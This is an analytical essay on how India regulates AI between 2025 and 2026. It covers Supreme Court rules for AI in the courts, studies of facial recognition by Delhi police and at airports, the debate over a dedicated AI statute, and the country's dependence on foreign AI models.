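In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a petition to curb unregulated AI in the judicial system. The judges said they knew of the dangers but could deal with them better through administrative measures than through a judgment, according to The Week's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary* (2025).

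On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court released draft regulations on AI for every court in the country. A committee under Justice P.S. Narasimha prepared them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The draft allows AI for research, drafting, translation and transcription, and requires lawyers to tell the court when they use it to prepare pleadings or evidence. It bars AI from deciding cases or predicting bail outcomes, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*.

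This is close to the framework that Vidhi's charter was meant to start a discussion about, but it came more than six years after SUVAS. The public had 17 days to comment. Alternative Law Forum, a legal rights group, objected that the court was adopting AI without first studying how courts already used it or weighing the costs and benefits. The strategy paper had also recommended that kind of evaluation.

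The draft also leaves the status of the strategy paper's second generation of tools somewhat unclear. A program that sets the compensation for a road accident would be deciding the case, while one that only extracts the facts for the judge probably would not. A program that suggests a figure for an overworked judge to approve falls somewhere in between. This matters in practice because the government has announced plans for AI to help judges deal faster with traffic cases and petty crime.

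### A study of Delhi's police stations

Vidhi was much more critical of the police. In 2021 Jai Vipra, a researcher there, published an empirical study of how facial recognition might affect different groups in Delhi. Vidhi's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* explains the method, and ThePrint's *Muslims more likely to be targeted by Delhi Police* carries the same text under her name, with a note that the views are personal.

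Vipra reasoned that facial recognition's mistakes will fall most often on the people the police already watch most closely. To identify these people, she laid the population of Delhi's wards over a map of police station boundaries. She treated a small population in a station's area as a sign of heavy policing, because it means more stations per person.

The lowest fifth consisted of 34 station areas with fewer than 46,000 residents each. Vipra set aside 14 of them, such as Parliament Street and Connaught Place, because few civilians live there or they contain important government or diplomatic buildings. In nearly half of the remaining 20, she estimated that Muslims made up more than 12.86% of residents, their average share across Delhi.

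She also filed right to information requests for the locations of police cameras, but received data for only a few districts. The cameras were unevenly spread and some did not work. She found no clear pattern and drew no conclusion about bias.

Vipra concluded that police use of facial recognition in Delhi "will almost inevitably disproportionately affect Muslims" and recommended that the police halt it until the public and its representatives had examined the questions of equality and over-policing. She added that even an unbiased system could harm privacy and liberty.

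She cautioned that her data could not show that anyone had placed police stations to target Muslims. The study also contains no facial recognition results, so it cannot show how often the police misidentify anyone. The number of stations is a rough measure of policing, since one station may have far more officers than another. The study also treats an area where 13% of residents are Muslim the same as one where 60% are.

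The published summary also gives no comparable figure for the rest of Delhi. If nearly half of the less policed areas also had an above-average Muslim share, the finding would mean little. That seems unlikely, because when a minority is concentrated in a few places, most other areas fall below the average. Still, the argument is incomplete without the comparison. As it stands, the study is a good reason to test for discrimination before using the technology, but "almost inevitably" is too strong.

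Later reporting supports her concern about mistakes more than her claim about religion. Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, found that police had arrested people solely on the basis of facial recognition. These cases show that the harm is real but can't establish whether it falls more heavily on one group.

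### Facial recognition at airports

NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, then hired Vidhi to study facial recognition. It wanted to test its principles for responsible AI on Digi Yatra, a voluntary scheme that lets air passengers use their faces in place of paper documents. In Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Leveraging Responsible Tech*, NITI Aayog gives Vidhi's "independent research on the risks posed by unregulated facial recognition" as one reason for the commission.

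*Responsible AI for All* (2022), NITI Aayog's draft for public comment, credits Jauhar, Vipra, Dhruv Somayajula and Trishee Goyal of Vidhi, and Saurabh Thukral and Rishabh Bezbaruah of NITI Aayog. It does not name Sengupta. The final version, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), states that NITI Aayog paid for the work but Vidhi alone is responsible for its findings.

Vidhi's team distinguished between two uses of facial recognition. An airport gate compares a passenger's face with that passenger's own photograph, usually with consent. A police camera compares each face with a whole database, often without the person knowing. Searching a database produces many more false matches. If a system mistakes one stranger for another once in every 10,000 comparisons, checking one passer-by against 100,000 photographs will produce about ten false matches.

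The team took its legal test from the three conditions in the Puttaswamy judgment and from the 2018 Aadhaar ruling, which divided the third condition, proportionality, into four steps. A measure must have a legitimate goal, be a suitable way to reach it, have no equally effective alternative that is less restrictive, and not affect the person disproportionately.

The team wrote that Digi Yatra would have to satisfy Puttaswamy if it became mandatory in any way, and would probably struggle to do so. Shorter queues are a legitimate goal, and face scans may well help. But security staff can already check identity documents by hand, so the government would have to show that manual checks work less well. It would also need a legal basis, and Digi Yatra began as a ministry policy.

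The team recommended that passengers always be able to choose a manual check, and that the head of a family not be able to consent for a spouse or dependent parents. It said data should be shared with cab companies and other businesses only if passengers opt in. The policy promised to delete face data 24 hours after departure but let the system change that setting for security reasons, and the team wanted an ethics committee to define those exceptions. It also recommended that any sharing with security agencies meet the Puttaswamy test.

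The team recommended that future systems in the public and private sectors be subject to independent audits, human review of doubtful matches and a clear rule on who is liable for harm. They also wanted developers to publish accuracy rates for different groups, citing an audit of four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls that found average error rates of about 0.5% for men and 3% for women.

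The final paper was partly out of date when it appeared. Parliament had passed the DPDP Act eight months earlier, but the paper still recommended that a "prospective data protection law" require explicit consent. It was also slightly milder than the draft in places. For example, it dropped the phrase "including through covert means" from the draft's statement that cameras can capture faces from a distance.

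The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, made the more important objection that the draft failed to address the dangers of police use of facial recognition, according to MediaNama. That is partly unfair, because the paper describes those dangers at length and applies the Puttaswamy test to all government use. But the team chose or accepted a voluntary airport scheme as the test case, and did not repeat Vipra's call for a halt, even though she was a member. They also accepted that the state could keep some urgent surveillance secret, which is where the police would most want an exception.

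The Delhi police have since expanded their system. In February 2026 they launched a network with 2,100 AI-enabled cameras and plans for 10,000, in addition to more than 15,000 older ones, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. The network can detect faces, read number plates and measure crowd density. In July, police cameras at the Jantar Mantar protest site identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. This was the live, one-to-many use that Vidhi's team had considered the most dangerous. The DPDP Act may not help much, since the government will be able to exempt the police from it.

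### The Supreme Court declines to set rules for the government

On 13 August 2026, three Supreme Court judges heard a petition about AI in government from advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami. The Free Press Journal reported that he wanted binding guidelines for "high-risk" systems in welfare, policing, surveillance and content regulation, including systems that can affect people's access to food, wages and pensions. He also asked for compulsory impact assessments and bias audits, according to LiveLaw (2026).

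At the hearing he pressed a more modest request, that the government disclose every high-risk AI system its ministries and agencies used or planned to use. The judges would not order even that, saying, "It is a highly technical issue and it is in policy domain," Deccan Chronicle's *SC Pushes Authorities to Shape Clear AI Ethics Guidelines* reported. They expressed no opinion on the merits but told the government to consider a written submission that Goswami had made in February.

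Chief Justice Surya Kant added that the judiciary had already regulated its own use of AI well. The court was therefore willing to write detailed rules for judges but left the government to write its own. A reasonable argument for this is that judges run the courts but not welfare offices. Sengupta took a similar position in 2017, when he urged the court to leave data protection to legislation.

But the case for deference is weak on disclosure, because listing systems takes little technical judgment and commits the government to no particular policy. Vidhi's airport team had recommended that governments disclose their facial recognition systems as a rule, so that people could exercise their right to privacy. Without disclosure, someone arrested over a false match may never learn that police used facial recognition.

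## Whether and how India should legislate on AI, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law" on AI. By July 2026, MeitY was saying that India may need one. Sengupta's CV lists one newspaper column on AI from these years, about sovereignty. Sovereignty overlaps with the debate about a statute, but a law that protects Indians from harmful AI would not necessarily make India less dependent on foreign AI.

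### How the government changed its position

The 2023 statement was never quite settled policy. Carnegie India (2024) found that since 2022 the government had alternated between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, which caused some confusion. In March 2024, for example, MeitY told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users, then dropped the demand two weeks later.

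A MeitY subcommittee then examined whether India's existing laws on information technology, criminal procedure, cyber security, data protection and intellectual property were enough to regulate AI. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, the subcommittee worried that a fragmented approach would be inefficient and recommended a body with real powers to coordinate the ministries.

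In November 2025 the government published its non-binding AI Governance Guidelines. As the technology lawyer Narendran explains in *India AI Note*, they mainly recommend applying existing laws to AI, with amendments where necessary. Under this approach, the legal test is what a system does to people, whatever technology it uses. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* called the guidelines "as light-touch as any AI regulation can conceivably be", which accurately describes their legal force.

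India's first binding rules on AI took effect on 20 February 2026. They require platforms to label realistic AI-generated audio, images and video, including deepfakes. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes that MeitY made the rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and that they apply only to intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans, for example, has no duties under them.

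Pressure for a broader law grew quickly after that. A parliamentary committee called for one in March. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that on 11 June Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told the news agency PTI that India needed a new law specific to AI. MeitY's own statement followed in July. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, explained in Free Press Journal's *Time To Think Of Dedicated Law To Regulate AI* that the current rules deal with deepfakes and synthetic content, but may no longer be enough because AI is growing so fast.

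At the end of September the government was still saying only that India may need a law. This was a big change from its 2023 position, but it left open whether the law would cover developers, users, government departments or all three.

### Sengupta on AI and sovereignty

Sengupta's column "New Colonialists" appeared in the Kolkata newspaper The Telegraph on 18 February 2026, while the government was hosting an international AI summit in New Delhi. He describes it in his CV as "on preserving sovereignty and autonomy in the AI age", but doesn't say there whether the colonialists are foreign companies, foreign governments or both, or whether he favours a particular legal remedy.

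He had used a similar comparison before. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy lists among his articles a December 2018 column headlined "A digital Dandi March", after Gandhi's 1930 walk to the sea to make salt in defiance of the British monopoly. Here the legal remedy was clear, as the rest of the headline called for data localisation to preserve India's sovereignty and enable fair competition.

Other headlines from those years make similar points. One from April 2018 called for strong rules to keep the internet fair as well as free, and one from February 2019 warned that social media platforms might threaten the nation state. In June 2019, another said that India needed "innovation in lawmaking" to keep up with TikTok and Bitcoin. Newspaper editors often write the headlines, so the wording may not be his. Together, though, they suggest that he had long seen large technology companies as a challenge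 to the state's authority, and law as part of the answer.

The clearest legal proposal on AI with his name on it is still the 2021 strategy paper on courts. Its main safeguard was a charter for one institution, which is much closer to the government's later guidelines than to a general AI statute. For personal data, however, he argued for comprehensive legislation and helped draft it. His record could be used to predict either position on an AI law, but not very safely. The selected drafting assignments in his CV run to 2025 and do not include an AI bill.

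*Crafting a Legal Regime for India's AI Ambitions*, published in the magazine *India's World*, may also be by Sengupta, since the magazine lists him as a contributor, but his authorship is unconfirmed. The article discusses what kind of regulation could account for benefits and harms that are still partly unknown, and argues that the answer will decide whether India gains from AI or falls behind other major powers.

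Sovereignty is a common theme in articles published by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. "AI for AI" (2021) discusses developing AI for a self-reliant India, and "Big Yard, Iron Fences" argues that the country must pursue AI sovereignty now. The latter's title plays on "small yard, high fence", an American slogan for strict controls on a few key technologies.

Its website also carries constitutional objections to the synthetic media rules, including a guest post on the final version. An article on the 2025 draft calls it "unconstitutional by design" because of prior restraint (stopping speech before publication) and compelled speech (here including a mandatory label). These are not Sengupta's statements, but they are a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI law, because rules against deepfakes also regulate satire and political speech, and an Act of Parliament would face the same constitutional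 test as the ministry's rules.

### What existing law can do

Copyright is an example of an old statute being applied to a new technology. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, report his preliminary view that training a language model on stored literary works counts as fair use under the Copyright Act of 1957.

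The court gave a provisional answer without an AI law, but this took about 20 months, and the judge had to rely on an exception that Parliament wrote long before anyone trained a language model. If Parliament thinks AI companies should pay news agencies, it will probably have to legislate, though an amendment to the Copyright Act would be enough.

A related argument is that each regulator should write AI rules for its own field. JGU, a private university near Delhi, published a version of this argument in 2026 under the byline of Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law. Bose warns that India already has overlapping rules and that a proposed law on digital competition would add to the overlap. Bose prefers to leave the rules to experts in each sector while so much about AI remains unknown.

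This works well where a capable regulator exists. The central bank understands lending better than a new AI authority would, and can require banks to explain why a program rejected a loan applicant. It works less well for hiring software, which has no obvious regulator, and worst for the government's own systems, where the department that would write the rules is often the one using the system.

In *India's AI Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore but zero money for victims*, Agrawal illustrates this problem with the case of Dhuli Chand, a 102-year-old man in the state of Haryana whose pension stopped in 2022 because a government database had wrongly recorded him as dead. He joined a street procession to prove that he was alive. Agrawal complains that no statute specifies who is liable when a government algorithm makes such a mistake, or how much the victim should receive. The sum in her title, about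 104 billion rupees, is the budget of the government's programme to develop AI.

Existing law gives someone in his position some help. Officials generally have to give people a hearing before they take away a benefit, and a High Court can order the state to restart a pension. In serious cases it can award compensation for a breach of fundamental rights. From May 2027 he could also use the DPDP Act to ask for the record to be corrected.

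But all of these remedies depend on a very old man finding out what caused the error and pursuing the state over it. Most people who lose a small pension can't afford to do that. Existing law also doesn't clearly require the state to measure how often a program wrongly marks living people as dead before using it to cancel payments.

### What a dedicated statute could add

Pavan Duggal, a cyber lawyer, is among the most persistent advocates of a separate AI statute. In *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks* (2026), he argues that current law cannot deal with the risks of AI and proposes a National AI Accountability Authority to ensure that someone is legally answerable for AI systems. He wants India to develop its own approach instead of copying a foreign one. He also calls for a separate cyber security law and stronger data localisation, which brings him close to Sengupta's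 2018 position.

By September, Duggal was calling for strict rules on agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Chundawat (2026) reports in *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* that Duggal based his case on national security and human rights.

These two aims can conflict. The government mainly cited national security to justify exempting its agencies from data protection law, and it could easily do the same to exempt them from an AI law. Duggal's proposed authority would cover private uses of AI that no regulator covers now. Its value to Dhuli Chand would depend on whether it could investigate a government department and order the department to pay. Parliament never created the more independent data protection authority that Sengupta helped design.

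A simpler argument for binding rules is that cyber security is expensive, as Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* points out. Under a voluntary system, a company that pays for proper testing has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and customers usually can't tell the difference. The article accepts that premature rules could stifle innovation, but notes that banks, hospitals and the armed forces increasingly rely on AI without enforceable security standards designed for it. This is a good case for binding standards, although existing regulators could impose many of them.

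In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that the content of an AI law matters more than whether it passes. He proposes borrowing the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses, places strict duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. He also wants the law to hold the Indian state to the same standard as businesses.

The European Act treats software used to decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. Under a similar Indian law, Haryana would have had to test its database for errors, keep records and give an official the power to overrule its results. These steps might have saved Dhuli Chand's pension, but an official who has to approve thousands of cancellations a day may not look closely at any of them.

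Pattanaik also wants India to learn from Europe's mistakes. One lesson is about timing, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. India's own DPDP Act has also been slow. Almost nine years will have passed between its first draft and the date when most of its duties apply, and an AI law on that schedule would come into force around 2035.

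Parliament could write broad duties and let the government fill in the details, which would be faster and make the rules easier to update. But the DPDP Act took this approach and left the government a great deal of power.

On this evidence, the case for a general AI statute is weaker than the case for a short law on the government's own use of AI. Such a law could require departments to disclose the systems they use, test them before relying on them, warn people before cutting off a benefit and compensate them for mistakes. It wouldn't need to define every risk from AI or create a regulator for the whole economy, though it is the law ministers have the least incentive to propose.

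### Dependence on foreign AI

"New Colonialists" gained a concrete example four months after it appeared. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave the American company Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict its two most powerful models to US citizens. Anthropic could not build nationality checks in that time and withdrew the models from the market, according to ThePrint's *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026). Vaishnaw had called for an AI law the day before, so the cut-off cannot explain the government's change of mind.

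The episode supports Sengupta's concern about autonomy. It is a much weaker argument for an Indian AI statute, because Parliament cannot order an American company to disobey the American government. Data localisation would not have helped either, since a hospital that stored every patient record in Mumbai could still have lost access to the model that read them. ThePrint argues that India is more exposed than its recent progress suggests, and that its best defence is to help lead a coalition of countries.

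The other obvious defence is to build more at home, but that is hard. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* describes self-reliance across the whole AI supply chain as challenging and India as uncompetitive in computing power. The comparison with the Dandi March fails here because Gandhi's followers could make salt from seawater, whereas India still needs foreign chips to train large models.

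Jai Vipra, who wrote Vidhi's study of Delhi's police stations and is now at Cornell University, is also sceptical of the government's efforts. In *Towards AI sovereignty*, Vipra (2025) credits India with significant progress on computing capacity, connectivity and the basics of data protection, but finds that it lacks a coherent strategy for AI sovereignty. Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that light regulation combined with better access to data and infrastructure mostly benefits a few large foreign and Indian companies. If so, the government's policy could leave India as dependent as before, with fewer protections for the people affected.

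The government could still use the law to reduce dependence on foreign models by requiring hospitals, banks and its own departments to keep a fallback for any essential service that runs on one. The fallback could be a weaker model on their own computers or staff who can do the work by hand. A contract that promised six months' notice would have given little protection against a 90-minute order. Regulators could impose much of this requirement through procurement rules and licences, without waiting for an AI Act.
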